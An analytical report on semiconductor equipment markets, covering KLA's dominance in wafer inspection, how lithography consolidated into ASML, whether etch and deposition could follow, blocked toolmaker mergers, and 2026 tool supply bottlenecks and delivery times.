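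KLA's share of optical inspection is probably higher than its share of the whole market, because its rivals are strongest in electron-beam tools. If those tools made up a fifth of the market that Castellano measures and KLA sold a fifth of them, KLA would need about 87% of the rest to reach 73.8% overall.

### Light sources, lenses and patents

KLA told investors in March 2026 that its proprietary hardware and custom optics set it apart, according to Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026). The claim is plausible because glass bends short wavelengths more than long ones, so a lens that focuses a wide range of wavelengths to one point needs many carefully matched elements. Few materials let deep ultraviolet light through, which further limits the choice of lens materials.

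Even so, inspection optics are easier to make than an EUV scanner's. An inspection lens has to form a steady image of the wafer but does not have to place a new pattern on it, and DUV light allows much looser tolerances than EUV light would. Rivals have also built such tools. Applied Materials bought an Israeli maker of optical inspection tools in 1997, the year KLA took its present form. Almost three decades later, Applied has less than a tenth of the whole metrology and inspection market. Its machines find defects, so a lack of basic optical know-how cannot be the main reason its share is so low.

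Patents don't seem to be the main barrier either. KLA owned more than 8,500 active patents in June 2025, but it says in its *2025 Letter to Stockholders* (2025), which includes the annual report, that no single patent is essential to the company. It also warns that competitors might independently develop similar technology.

### Records of past defects

Inspection software has to separate real defects from false alarms among thousands of flagged locations, then sort the defects by type. A company that has done this for decades has more examples to train its software on. KLA sells programs that classify defects and combine data from inspection, metrology and process tools, and it told investors that it uses AI to detect defects.

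It is hard for outsiders to judge how valuable KLA's defect images are. Each new generation of chips has new materials and shapes, so older images become less relevant. The images also come from customers' wafers, and chipmakers restrict what suppliers can do with them. If a fab wanted a second supplier, it could give that supplier labelled images of defects from the fab's own wafers.

Applied is the leading maker of the electron microscopes that fabs use to review possible defects. Its engineers have therefore seen close-up pictures of a very large number of defects, yet it has not won much of the optical inspection market. Close-up pictures may not help much in recognising the same defects in blurred optical images, but Applied should still have come closer to KLA if past images were the main source of KLA's lead.

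### Engineers in customers' fabs

On KLA's July 2026 earnings call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why process control (metrology and inspection) is harder to replicate than other tools. The chief executive, Rick Wallace, replied that many companies around the world have tried to enter the field. He attributed KLA's advantage to the way it integrates its technologies and works with its customers (*Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

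Wallace has an obvious interest in giving this answer, but it fits how fabs use the tools. A chipmaker developing a new process doesn't know which defects will hurt its yield, and has to find out by inspecting wafers, reviewing the results and adjusting the tool's settings for each layer. KLA has more than 1,600 applications engineers who help with this, according to Quartr. By the time the process reaches volume production, the fab has based its alarms on KLA's measurements. KLA says its customers' most important requirement is that automated inspection fits easily into their existing processes.

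If a chipmaker changed inspection suppliers, its new defect counts would no longer match its historical records. If a new tool finds 30% more defects than the old one, engineers have to work out whether the process has got worse or the tool is more sensitive.

KLA's *Annual report* (2026) states that the company can treat acceptance of a tool as a formality if the customer has already accepted the same model with the same specifications.

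Close work with customers cannot fully explain KLA's lead, because Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron also have engineers in every leading fab. Lam's position in etch depends partly on the same kind of work, yet Lam still faces strong competitors there.

### Service income and research spending

Quartr reports that KLA has more than 57,000 tools installed, with a median life of 24 years, and earns more from servicing a tool over its life than from selling it. Service brought in $820 million in the quarter to June 2026, or 22% of revenue, and about 80% of that service income is under contract. This income continues when chipmakers stop buying machines. KLA says it has kept up its engineering work even in downturns.

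Service income does not set KLA apart from other toolmakers. Lam gets a larger share of its revenue from customer support, though that category is broader than KLA's service category. If service income alone protected a company from competition, Lam should be better protected than KLA.

Research spending gives KLA a clearer advantage. KLA spent $399 million on R&D in the same quarter, a rate of about $1.6 billion a year. Castellano's figures imply that Applied sold about $1.3 billion of metrology and inspection tools in 2025. To match KLA's budget, Applied would have had to spend more on developing these tools than it earned from selling them. About a tenth of KLA's revenue comes from other products, but its R&D budget would exceed Applied's sales even if it were a tenth smaller.

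Applied spends more than KLA on R&D across all its products, so it could afford a larger effort in inspection if it expected to earn the money back. But KLA can spread the cost of a new tool over many more sales. If a new optical inspector cost $500 million to develop and the leading supplier sold 200 of them, it would need to recover $2.5 million on each. A rival that sold 30 would need to recover almost $17 million on each.

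This arithmetic applies less to a narrow product, because KLA's R&D has to cover inspection, metrology, reticles, chemical monitoring, packaging and circuit boards. A specialist with a far smaller total R&D budget could outspend KLA on one type of tool.

### Companies that KLA bought or merged with

KLA Instruments and Tencor Instruments merged in 1997, when each had been in business for about 20 years. KLA Instruments was strong in finding defects on patterned wafers and reticles, while Tencor was known for measuring films and inspecting bare wafers. The merged company could offer a fab most of the inspection and measurement tools it needed, and it later bought smaller makers of wafer and film measurement equipment.

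The merger widened KLA's product range but does less to explain why its tools sold well, since both companies were already leaders in what they made. KLA's 2019 purchase of Orbotech, which included a business making etch and deposition tools, suggests that an acquisition alone may not be enough to make a company a market leader. That segment sells mostly to makers of sensors, radio chips and power chips, and brought in about 5% of KLA's revenue in the year to June 2025. KLA's money and customers did not make it a major supplier of etchers for processors, though it may not have tried to become one.

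None of the proposed causes seems strong enough on its own to explain KLA's lead. Applied Materials has had the optics, customers, images and money for years, yet its share fell in 2025. The most plausible explanation is that KLA's advantages reinforce one another. Its sales pay for more R&D, which helps it place new tools in fabs' development lines early, and those fabs then set up their processes around its measurements.

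### A test that does not ruin wafers

A newcomer should find it easier to prove an inspection tool than an etcher, because inspecting a wafer with light doesn't damage it. A fab can run the same wafer through KLA's tool and a rival's, use an electron microscope to check the places where the results differ, and have a useful comparison within days. An etcher changes the wafer, so a bad one destroys chips, and the fab may wait months to learn how much yield it lost. Electron-beam tools can charge the surface or shrink the resist, but a fab can test them on a few wafers that it doesn't plan to sell.

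The slow loop that holds back new etchers matters less for inspection tools, though it still takes months to prove that a tool stays reliable and to learn which of the defects it finds reduce yield. If a rival matched KLA's sensitivity and speed, fabs could see it fairly quickly, and they have a strong reason to want a second supplier. KLA's share has still risen, which suggests that its performance lead is real, at least for the defects that are hardest to detect.

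Fabs are also cautious because missed defects are expensive. Castellano estimates that a TSMC wafer costs about $21,760 at 3 nanometres and $13,540 at 5 nanometres, so losing a carrier of 25 wafers at 3 nanometres costs about $544,000. If a faulty chamber processed 12 wafers an hour and nobody noticed for a day, the fab could lose 288 wafers, worth $6.3 million when finished. Partly processed wafers are worth less, but a cheaper inspection tool that missed one such fault a year would probably lose the fab more money than it saved.

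### Where other companies lead

KLA names Applied Materials, ASML, Hitachi High-Tech, Onto Innovation and Lasertec among its competitors. Four of them lead in at least one type of tool:

| Tool | What it does | Leading maker |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-dimension electron microscope | Measures the width of printed and etched features | Hitachi High-Tech |
| Electron-beam review | Takes close-up pictures of places that inspection has marked | Applied Materials |
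| Multi-beam inspection | Searches for very small or hidden defects with many beams | ASML, through its HMI unit |
| EUV inspection of patterned reticles | Searches a patterned reticle with 13.5-nanometre light | Lasertec |

Three of these tools use electrons, and KLA's skill in optics is little help with them. A critical-dimension microscope has to produce the same measurement of a line each time, to within a fraction of a nanometre. Han and colleagues note that fabs use it widely because it combines high resolution with reasonable speed. Hitachi's long experience with electron microscopes probably mattered more for this tool than KLA's relationships with chipmakers.

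ASML entered electron-beam inspection in 2016 by buying the Taiwanese company Hermes Microvision. Its multi-beam tools have used 25 beams, and by the arithmetic above they are still far too slow to scan whole wafers at fine resolution. But ASML can use its knowledge of the scanner to predict where a pattern is most likely to fail and point the beams there.

Lasertec, a Japanese company that had made reticle inspection tools for decades, took the lead in inspecting EUV reticles by using EUV light. These reticles have thin reflecting layers, and a tiny bump beneath the layers can spoil the printed pattern yet barely show up at longer wavelengths. Under EUV light, the flaw appears much as it will in the scanner. Lasertec introduced its EUV machine for patterned reticles in 2019. The tool needs an EUV source, but one far less powerful than a scanner's, because it lights only a very small area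 at a time.

KLA's tools inspect EUV reticles using wavelengths longer than EUV, and a fab can also print a test wafer and look for flaws that repeat in every field. Both methods compete to some extent with Lasertec's. KLA said in January 2026 that it was gaining share in reticle inspection, electron-beam tools and broadband plasma inspection. If so, the other leaders may find it harder to keep their positions.

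The success of companies such as Lasertec suggests that KLA can be beaten in some measurement markets. It is weaker evidence that the tools are easy to duplicate, because each of these markets also has few suppliers, all of them established companies with long experience. The tools also do different jobs, so a fab that cannot get enough of KLA's optical inspectors cannot make up the difference with Lasertec's reticle tools.

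### Chinese inspection tools

Several Chinese companies sell metrology and inspection tools, mostly for older chips. The nodes below follow the companies' public descriptions, which are claims and not test results:

| Company | Types of tool | Node |
|---|---|---|
| Skyverse | Film and surface measurement; optical inspection of bare and patterned wafers | Mostly 28 nanometres and older |
| Jingce | Optical measurement of films and features; electron-beam tools | Mostly 28 nanometres and older |
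| RSIC | Optical measurement of films and features | 28 nanometres and older, with some validation at 14 |
| Dongfang Jingyuan | Electron-beam inspection and feature measurement | 28 nanometres |
| SiCarrier | Metrology, among about 30 tools of all kinds | Not confirmed |

A process node is as vague a description of inspection and metrology tools as it is of etchers. In a 28-nanometre process, measuring the thickness of a flat film is much easier than searching the same wafer's finished pattern for defects. Tom's Hardware reported that SiCarrier had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) of orders by September 2025, but the figure also includes its etch, deposition and test tools.

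Chinese makers also have to compete with KLA at older nodes, where it sells certified, refurbished versions of its earlier models. A fab that wants something cheaper than a new KLA machine may be able to buy one of these.

Published localisation rates group easy measurement and hard inspection together. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) puts the combined rate for 2025 at around 12%, close to Bernstein's 10% and about half the Chinese industry association's 25%. Yole Group puts deposition, etch and cleaning, and polishing all above 30%, and says high-end metrology still depends heavily on foreign suppliers.

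These overall rates could hide a lack of Chinese inspection tools. As a rough guide, if Chinese fabs divided their spending as KLA's customers do, 69% would go to wafer inspection. Chinese makers could then reach 12% overall by supplying 39% of the rest and no inspection tools. To reach 25% the same way, they would have to supply 81% of the rest, which is hard to believe while KLA, Hitachi and others sell there. Either Chinese makers already sell a fair number of inspection tools, or the 25% counts machines rather than money. Some inspection is also fairly simple, such as looking for particles on bare wafers, so even a figure for inspection alone would not show how close Chinese tools are to KLA's best.

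In his question to Wallace, Arya guessed that Chinese memory makers already buy most of their process control tools locally. If both his guess and Yole's 12% are right, memory makers account for at most about a quarter of China's spending on these tools, even if every other fab buys only foreign ones. Memory makers under export controls may have switched to local tools much more than the average fab, but the public figures do not show it.

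Total sales and sales of etch and deposition tools don't show which company leads in inspection. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etch and deposition, but those tools are only a sideline for KLA. Naura ranks above KLA in total sales, but KLA's revenue was $13.58 billion in the year to June 2026, according to I-Connect007 (2026), and most of it came from tools that Naura is not known for selling.

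A weakness in inspection also affects the rest of China's tool industry. Toolmakers use KLA's products to develop and qualify their own machines, and an etch company has to find the particles and uneven trenches its machines produce before it can fix them. If Chinese companies lost access to foreign inspection tools, their etch and deposition tools would probably improve more slowly, even though those machines contain no KLA parts.

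## Whether process equipment could shrink to one vendor, as lithography did

KLA's large share of inspection suggests that a tool market can come close to having one seller even when several capable firms compete in it. Lithography has consolidated further. *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems* (Adner and Kapoor, 2008) counts 33 firms that sold lithography tools at some point between 1962 and 2005. Today only ASML sells EUV scanners, and only Nikon competes with it in volume in the best DUV machines. If the same forces are at work in etch and deposition, fabs might eventually have only one supplier for each process tool.

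### Four changes of leader

The first lithography tools, called contact aligners, pressed the mask (an older name for the reticle) against the wafer, which damaged both. Proximity aligners held the mask slightly above the wafer. In 1974 the American company Perkin-Elmer introduced a machine that used mirrors to project the mask's image onto the wafer without contact. GCA, also American, then built the stepper, which exposes one small area of the wafer through a lens and then moves the wafer to expose the next. Nikon's second-generation stepper had larger lenses and aligned each area separately.

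Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, collected research costs and sales for every development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than 100 people. They found that a different firm took the lead each time.

| Generation | Leader's share of sales | Share of the leader in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
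| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

These are shares of cumulative sales up to 1986, when the second-generation stepper was still new, so Nikon's figure is the least settled.

### Why the leaders did not follow

Most of the old leaders invested heavily in the next machine and already understood its parts. Henderson and Clark argue that these companies misjudged how the parts had to work together. They call knowledge of how parts work together architectural knowledge, as distinct from knowledge of the components. A company that has made one design for years builds architectural knowledge into its departments and habits, so its engineers may not notice when it goes out of date.

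Their main example is Kasper, which had about half of the contact aligner market in 1973. In a contact aligner, a mechanism separates the mask from the wafer while the operator lines them up. Its accuracy hardly matters, because the two touch again during the exposure. In a proximity aligner, the same mechanism has to hold a precise, even gap throughout the exposure. Kasper sold a proximity aligner before Canon did, but Kasper had only slightly modified the old mechanism. When customers complained, it blamed errors in their processing, which had usually been the cause with its contact aligners. Its engineers examined Canon's machine and judged it a copy of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

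Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly predicted how each component of the stepper would improve, but not how much improved lenses and resists would achieve together. GCA had organised its engineers by component, so few were responsible for how the optics fitted into the rest of the machine, which was where Nikon had made its gains. GCA at first called Nikon's stepper a copy.

Kasper also changed its top managers several times and struggled with high-volume manufacturing. GCA bought its lenses from Zeiss, and Chuma, in *Increasing Complexity and Limits of Organization in the Microlithography Industry*, thinks this helps explain why it eventually withdrew. GCA had about 90% of the stepper market around 1980, according to Chuma and Aoshima's *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*, but Nikon had eager customers nearby. Japanese chipmakers, who bought from Nikon, went on to take more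 than 90% of the market for a new generation of memory chip.

Statistical work supports the claim that the leaders' problem was more than a lack of effort. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, found that established lithography firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements, but their research was much less productive than the newcomers' when they tried to exploit a radical change. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, all the changes studied were incremental in economic terms, but some made the firms' existing ways of working obsolete. That allowed Henderson to separate a firm's incentive to invest from its ability to use the results.

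Architectural change explains why the leader in lithography kept changing, but not why only one firm remained. Each change replaced one leader with another, and in the mid-1990s chipmakers could still buy from Nikon, Canon, ASML and a few smaller companies. This suggests that architectural change threatens a monopoly more than it helps create one.

### How ASML overtook Nikon and Canon

Philips and ASM International set up ASML in 1984, and it lost money for years. Chuma and Aoshima put its market share at 14% in 1995 and 30% in 2000. Over the same period Nikon fell from 45% to 36% and Canon from 29% to 21%. In the first half of 2002 ASML took the lead with 45%.

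Both papers reject the popular explanation that ASML succeeded by designing a modular machine and buying the modules from specialists. Zeiss and Philips worked so closely with ASML as suppliers that the three companies operated much like one integrated manufacturer, so ASML differed less from Nikon and Canon than it seemed to. ASML's machines also needed careful tuning after assembly. Around 2000, ASML took 20 to 30 days to customise a machine and about as long again to test it in the customer's fab, while Nikon took 40 to 60 days to customise and 30 to 50 to test.

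Chuma's own explanation concerns how the companies developed their machines. From the mid-1990s, chipmakers were printing features smaller than the wavelength of the light. A faulty pattern could come from the mask, the resist, the lens or a neighbouring process step, and no single company understood all of them. ASML had divided its design into rough modules, so outside specialists could see where their work fitted even though the finished machine was tightly integrated. It also sent its prototypes to IMEC, a Belgian research centre. A project that began there in 1999 had 42 researchers, including seven from ASML, 13 from five chipmakers and 17 from five resist companies. ASML and its partners increasingly wrote conference papers with other firms, while Nikon mostly published alone.

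The conference papers are weaker evidence than they look, because chipmakers have more reason to work with a supplier they already buy from. Chuma also ran regressions on each company's market share from 1986 to 2003. Nikon's share rose and fell with Japan's share of world chip sales, but it was also lower after DUV tools became dominant, while ASML's was higher. With only 18 years of data, the regressions can't separate the effect of the switch to DUV from the effects of other changes in the late 1990s, such as the growth of TSMC, which was an ally of Philips and bought from ASML.

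Nikon and Canon also lost their advantage in lenses. Industry experts told Chuma and Aoshima that the two companies had better lenses until the mid-1990s. New methods of measuring lens errors then let all three suppliers trace each error to its cause, and the difference almost disappeared.

### Immersion, EUV and the customers' money

Chuma's data end just before the two changes that left ASML alone at the leading edge. Toolmakers had expected to move from 193-nanometre light to 157 nanometres, and ASML installed a 157-nanometre scanner at IMEC in 2004. Chipmakers chose immersion instead because it worked with their existing lasers. ASML's Twinscan machines had two wafer stages, so they could measure one wafer dry while exposing another through water. Canon never sold many immersion scanners. Nikon followed ASML and still sells them, so failure to recognise the importance of a new design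 explains this change less well than the earlier ones.

Experts in this industry have also been poor at predicting when a new technology will be needed. Henderson (1994) used the unexpectedly long life of optical lithography to question whether physics sets a predictable limit on a technology. In Adner and Kapoor's history, X-ray and electron-beam lithography attracted strong support as the technologies of the future, but neither became dominant. A company could therefore spend heavily on a workable technology before the industry needs it.

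EUV carried a much larger financial risk. Nikon built a prototype and then stopped, and Canon had given up earlier. Both knew how to design a scanner, but they would have had to pay for years of work on a machine that might never sell. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

In 2012 ASML asked its customers to help fund its research. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought 23% of the company for about €3.85 billion and promised another €1.38 billion for research over five years. ASML returned the money for the shares to its other shareholders, so only the €1.38 billion paid for engineering. Part of that was for tools to process 450-millimetre wafers, a project the industry later shelved. The three chipmakers compete with one another, but all needed the same scanner, and two development programmes would have cost them far more.

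Adner and Kapoor's study helps explain why nobody overtook ASML during the long delays that followed. They counted trade-journal articles about technical problems in each of nine generations. Problems with components, such as the lens and the light source, increased early entrants' market-share advantage over later ones. Problems with things the chipmaker has to supply separately, such as resists and masks, reduced that advantage and sometimes reversed it, because rivals had time to catch up. EUV had both kinds of problem. ASML kept its lead despite the delays in resists and masks because no rival was still developing a scanner.

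The study also found that companies making their own lenses had a larger advantage late in a generation than early on. ASML likewise moved toward owning its suppliers for EUV, buying Cymer in 2013 and a 24.9% stake in Zeiss's chip-optics business a few years later. The study covers one industry and could not measure how hard each new machine was for the toolmakers themselves, so it is only suggestive about EUV.

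### What makes a market shrink to one seller

Lithography seems to have shrunk to one seller because development costs rose faster than the number of machines sold per generation, and because every leading chipmaker needed much the same machine. Chuma reports that ASML's tools in 2000 had more than six times as many processors, and about eight times as many sensors and motors, as those of 1989. Doug Dunn, who had recently led ASML, believed that software teams doubled in size every four years. Makers sold hundreds of steppers a year in the 1990s, but ASML sold only 48 EUV scanners in 2025.

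If an EUV scanner sells for €180 million and half of that is left after the direct cost of building it, a company must sell 67 to recover €6 billion. ASML now sells that many in under a year and a half, so today's market could probably support two suppliers. But ASML shipped its hundredth EUV scanner only at the end of 2020, a decade after the first early production models. If Nikon had taken half of those 100 sales, neither company would have recovered its costs by then, even at today's prices and margins.

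The timing of the investment matters as much as the total, because a company had to commit to EUV years before anyone knew how many machines chipmakers would buy. Once demand was clear, a rival would have needed many more years to catch up.

### Whether etch and deposition work the same way

Process tools also cost more to develop with each generation, and their makers have to commit money early. But dry etch consists of separate jobs, and chipmakers often want different solutions to the same job, so a company can spend its limited budget on one of them.

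The number of vendors also depends on the size of the market. If toolmakers spend 15% of sales on R&D, the $18.5 billion dry etch market would pay for about $2.8 billion of research a year, enough for four companies that each needed $600 million a year to keep up. If one universal machine served the whole market and cost $2 billion a year to improve, the same budget would support only one company.

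The same calculation suggests that a small niche can end up with one seller even if its tool is fairly simple. On the same assumption, the $300 million market for dry stripping tools would fund $45 million of research a year. If each maker needed $30 million to keep up, that market alone could not support two. It actually has several suppliers, probably because companies such as Lam and Naura can reuse engineers and designs from their other tools.

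This breadth also helps a toolmaker survive a mistake. When GCA fell behind in steppers, it had little else to sell to the same customers. Applied Materials earns so much from PVD that it could lose an etch step and still pay for another attempt. But success in one kind of tool does not automatically carry over to another. Applied's hold on PVD has not made it the leader in etch, and KLA's strength in inspection did little for the etch business it bought.

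Changes in chip architecture could still change which vendor leads a niche. For years Lam was almost the only supplier of etchers for the deep memory channels in flash chips. In 2023 Tokyo Electron announced a cryogenic tool for etching them, and Lam followed with a new cryogenic process. It is not yet clear whether Lam will keep its lead in this step, but Tokyo Electron was able to challenge it because it already sold etchers for other jobs.

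### Steps that one company nearly owns

Some process steps are already close to having one seller. Tokyo Electron says it has about 90% of the market for coater-developers, the machines that spread resist on the wafer and develop it after exposure, and supplies all of those connected to EUV scanners. As in lithography, every chipmaker needs much the same machine, and coater-developers also have to work with one model of scanner. A shortage of them could hold up EUV production even if ASML delivered on time.

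PVD is the other clear case. CSET puts American companies' share of the market at 86% and does not publish Applied's share separately. Applied probably has nearly all of that 86%, since no other American company is known for a large business in these tools. If so, PVD's Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is about 7,500, compared with 10,000 for EUV. Langlois's figure for Applied's market share two decades earlier was almost the same, although he counted only cluster tools. Applied has therefore dominated PVD for a long time, but Naura was still able to enter the market.

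| Tool class | Share of the leading country, 2024 | What is known about single firms |
|---|---|---|
| PVD | United States, 86% | Applied probably has nearly all of it; Naura has 10% |
| CVD | United States, 78% | Applied and Lam lead; Piotech has about 4% |
| Polishing | United States, 60% | Applied leads; Hwatsing has about a tenth |
| Dry etch | United States, 59% | Lam leads; AMEC and Naura have about 5% each |
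| Dry strip | China and Japan, 35% each | Mattson leads, with about 28% |

In dry etch, even if one American and one Japanese company each made all of its country's sales, the index would be only about 4,400. The true figure is lower, because Lam competes with Applied and Tokyo Electron competes with Hitachi. Concentration in ALD is harder to estimate. ASM International estimates that it has more than half of the market for ALD tools that treat one wafer at a time, but other firms sell machines that treat wafers in batches.

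Market share across a whole tool class can hide a monopoly on one step. In flash memory, for example, a fab could choose between several etchers for most steps but have only one proven tool, Lam's, for the memory channel. Chipmakers rarely publish which tool they use for each step, so people outside the industry cannot count these cases reliably.

Concentration does not always fall as newcomers arrive, either. The American share of fabrication tools for advanced packaging rose 28 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, to 65%, the largest gain CSET found for any country in any class. Established makers can evidently take over a young market quickly, although CSET's figure combines several companies and many kinds of tool.

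### Mergers that regulators stopped

Mergers could also reduce the number of process equipment makers. Regulators have allowed some mergers between companies with different strengths. Applied bought Varian, the leading maker of tools that fire ions into wafers, in 2011, and Lam merged with the deposition specialist Novellus in 2012.

Applied Materials, the world's largest toolmaker, and Tokyo Electron, one of the next largest, agreed to merge in 2013. They offered to sell some businesses to satisfy regulators, but abandoned the merger in April 2015 after the US Department of Justice told them that the offer would not replace the competition lost. The department was particularly concerned about competition to develop equipment for future generations of chips. That concern extends beyond the tools on which the companies already competed, because either one might have entered a step that the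 other led.

Lam agreed to buy KLA in October 2015 for about $10.6 billion. The two companies sold mostly different tools, but the Department of Justice feared that the merged company could delay rival toolmakers' access to the KLA instruments they depend on. The companies abandoned the deal in October 2016.

Applied tried again in 2019, offering to buy Kokusai Electric, a Japanese maker of deposition and heat-treatment tools that process wafers in batches. This time China's regulator had not approved the purchase by the March 2021 deadline, and Applied dropped it. Most large toolmakers sell enough in China to need its approval for a merger, and Beijing has had less reason to grant it since the United States tightened export controls in 2022. A merger of the leading process toolmakers therefore looks unlikely for now.

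## Whether many vendors expand faster than one

Large mergers are unlikely, so fabs will probably still have a choice of suppliers for most process steps. Several toolmakers would seem able to raise output faster than one. The AI boom of 2026 tested this for the easiest kind of duplication, because chipmakers mostly wanted more copies of machines they already used. Orders for scanners, etchers, deposition tools and inspection tools all rose at about the same time.

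### What ASML can add before 2029

In April 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised shareholders that the company would not become the industry's bottleneck. This was a sensitive point because ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the Covid boom, according to *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (van Gerven, 2026). ASML responded by preparing extra capacity that it could switch on later, so its growth in 2026 is partly due to decisions it made several years earlier.

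Huxiu reports that ASML planned capacity for about 65 standard EUV scanners and 130 immersion scanners in 2026. ASML planned to raise both by 30% in 2027 and hoped to raise them another 30% in 2028, to about 110 EUV and 220 immersion scanners a year. It sold 44 standard EUV scanners in 2025, so EUV output would be about two and a half times as high three years later.

By October Fouquet had concluded that two increases of 30% "will not allow us to meet our customer demand", according to The Korea Times. He also told investors that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor, Khaleej Times reports. This seems to conflict with Patel's view that Zeiss's skilled staff are the scarce input, and with ASML's statement that Zeiss limits how many systems ASML can make. Fouquet had reason to reassure investors, but both claims could be true at different volumes, since Zeiss might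 be able to make enough mirrors for 110 scanners a year but not for 200.

If Fouquet is right, the limit until 2028 is ASML's own floor space, staff and assembly time. The company is expanding in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't open until 2029. Until then it plans to assemble scanners faster, upgrade machines already in fabs and introduce quicker models.

ASML could plausibly build the dozen extra scanners it is considering by assembling each one faster. Cutting the build time from 18 months to a little over 16 would let it build 122 scanners a year in the space needed for 110. Doubling output in the same space would require a nine-month build time, which looks far less likely.

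### How fast the other toolmakers grew

Lam Research has expanded quickly. Its revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was $8.22 billion, up 54% from a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *LRCX Stock Tumbles Overnight Despite Record Profits*. Customer support made up nearly $2.5 billion of this and grew 40%, so revenue from new leading-edge systems must have grown by about 60%.

Lam spent $258 million on capital projects that quarter and added about 1,900 employees. It also spent $1 billion buying back shares, so it does not seem to be short of money for factories. Because it outsources many of its modules, much of the expansion has to happen at its suppliers.

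Lam's rivals grew more slowly. Applied Materials' revenue rose 25% in the quarter to July, according to the Japanese business site 東洋経済オンライン in *米アプライド･マテリアルズの最新決算が映す｢AI半導体の供給逼迫｣ 顧客は2年先まで発注を確約*. SEMI reports that toolmakers' total billings in the second quarter of 2026 were 23% higher than a year earlier.

| Maker | What grew | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Standard EUV scanners, from 2025 sales to 2026 plan | About 48% |
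| ASML | Planned EUV and immersion capacity, 2027 and 2028 | 30% a year |
| Lam Research | Revenue from new systems, quarter to September 2026 | About 60% |
| Applied Materials | Revenue, quarter to July 2026 | 25% |
| KLA | Revenue, year to June 2026 | About 12% |
| All toolmakers | Billings, quarter to June 2026 | 23% |

The growth figures in the table are not directly comparable. ASML's figures count machines, while the others include price rises, and Huxiu warns that when prices are rising, spending on tools overstates the capacity it buys. KLA's figure also covers months before the surge. Most importantly, growth depends on how much customers order as well as how much a company can build. KLA may have grown slowly because fabs needed fewer extra inspection tools.

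Lam's jump also owed a lot to China, whose share of its revenue rose from 26% in the June quarter to 35% in the September quarter. Those shares imply that Chinese customers accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Lam expects China's share to fall substantially in the December quarter. Some of the factory capacity that served those customers could then build tools for fabs elsewhere, if those fabs want similar models.

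So the companies that make process tools did not clearly outgrow ASML as a group, though one of them did. Physical deliveries were rising, however. South Korea imported $3.44 billion of chipmaking equipment in September 2026, 50.8% more than a year earlier (이 and 설, *반도체 수출 첫 600억달러 돌파…장비株 실적 개선 기대*). In the first half of the year, imports rose 39.5% (Choi 2026, *New Fabs Line Up One After Another*).

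### Whether scanners are holding back the rest

Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, argued in June 2026 that etch, deposition and metrology tools are not easier to duplicate than EUV scanners. He expected spending on wafer fabrication equipment to rise 27% to $147 billion in 2026 and another 35% to $200 billion in 2027, according to *UBS, '반도체 장비 슈퍼사이클 초입' 평가*, an account of his note by the Korean broadcaster SBS. He thought ASML could sell more than $46 billion of systems in 2027, about 23% of that year's total, which would be enough to support the forecast spending.

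Arcuri thought clean-room space was the scarce input in early 2026, and that the shortage was easing as memory makers opened new fabs. If he is right, toolmakers did not face full demand until late in the year.

ASML's admission in October suggests that demand for scanners has outgrown his estimate. In July, SEMI (2026) forecast that sales of all chipmaking equipment, including machines for testing and packaging, would grow from $165.9 billion in 2026 to $229 billion in 2028. That is nearly 18% a year, well below the 30% ASML planned for its scanners. A scanner shortage would be hard to explain under that forecast unless chipmakers were also using more lithography per chip, as memory makers are.

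The largest buyers were less worried than ASML. TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion, and in October it kept its 2026 capital spending plan at $60 billion to $64 billion. An industry official told The Korea Times that it was difficult to call the situation a bottleneck yet, though one could form if demand stayed strong. TSMC's experience may not reflect that of other chipmakers, because a toolmaker has good reason to serve its biggest customer first. Huxiu argues that smaller chipmakers lose out when large ones reserve delivery slots.

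### How long fabs wait for process tools

In July 2026 the Korean electronics newspaper ETNews reported that delivery times for major tools from Applied Materials, ASML, Lam, Tokyo Electron and KLA had grown to 1.5 to 2 times their normal length, so a tool that used to arrive in six months could now take a year. iTiger, which published the story in English, says the five companies have about 70% of the market. Delivery times at a Korean company that supplies TSMC and Micron had grown from three or four months to between six and eight. 金融界's *消息称五大半导体制造设备供应商主要产品交付周期已延长50~100%* (2026) quotes an industry insider as saying that even toolmakers that had secured capacity early were running at full load, while those that had not were repeatedly late.

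News sites in Taiwan, China, Russia and Germany repeated these figures, so their coverage adds little evidence. Other estimates vary. TrendForce relays a report from Ijiwei that delivery times for conventional etch and deposition tools had doubled to 12 months. Rißka, in *Fabrikausrüstung*, cites a Chinese report of 18 to 24 months for tools that process wafers, including scanners.

Published figures for normal delivery times also differ. *반도체 장비, 3년뒤 계약까지 줄섰다* (권, 2026), a later ETNews article, gives three to six months, while The Korea Times gives 18 months to two years. The Korea Times article is mainly about ASML, so its figure may describe scanners. Scanners do seem to have the longer queue. Choi reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have already secured EUV orders through 2028, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said orders were building up two years ahead, which the company had not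 seen for many years.

By November, according to 권, the five large toolmakers were finishing their contracts for delivery in 2028, and some had begun to discuss orders for 2029. Chipmakers normally open these talks six to 12 months before they need a tool, but some waits had reached two years or more. ASML said in October that it was holding off on orders for 2029 and 2030 because it did not want early customers to take every slot before others had ordered.

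### How much of the wait is early ordering

A toolmaker's queue of unfilled orders can double because customers need more tools or only because they order earlier, so its length alone is not enough to identify a shortage. Suppose a company delivers 100 tools a month and its customers order six months ahead, so it has 600 unfilled orders. If every customer decides to order 12 months ahead, another 600 orders arrive and the wait becomes 12 months. If customers instead needed 130 tools a month and the company still made 100, the queue would grow by the same 600 orders in 20 months.

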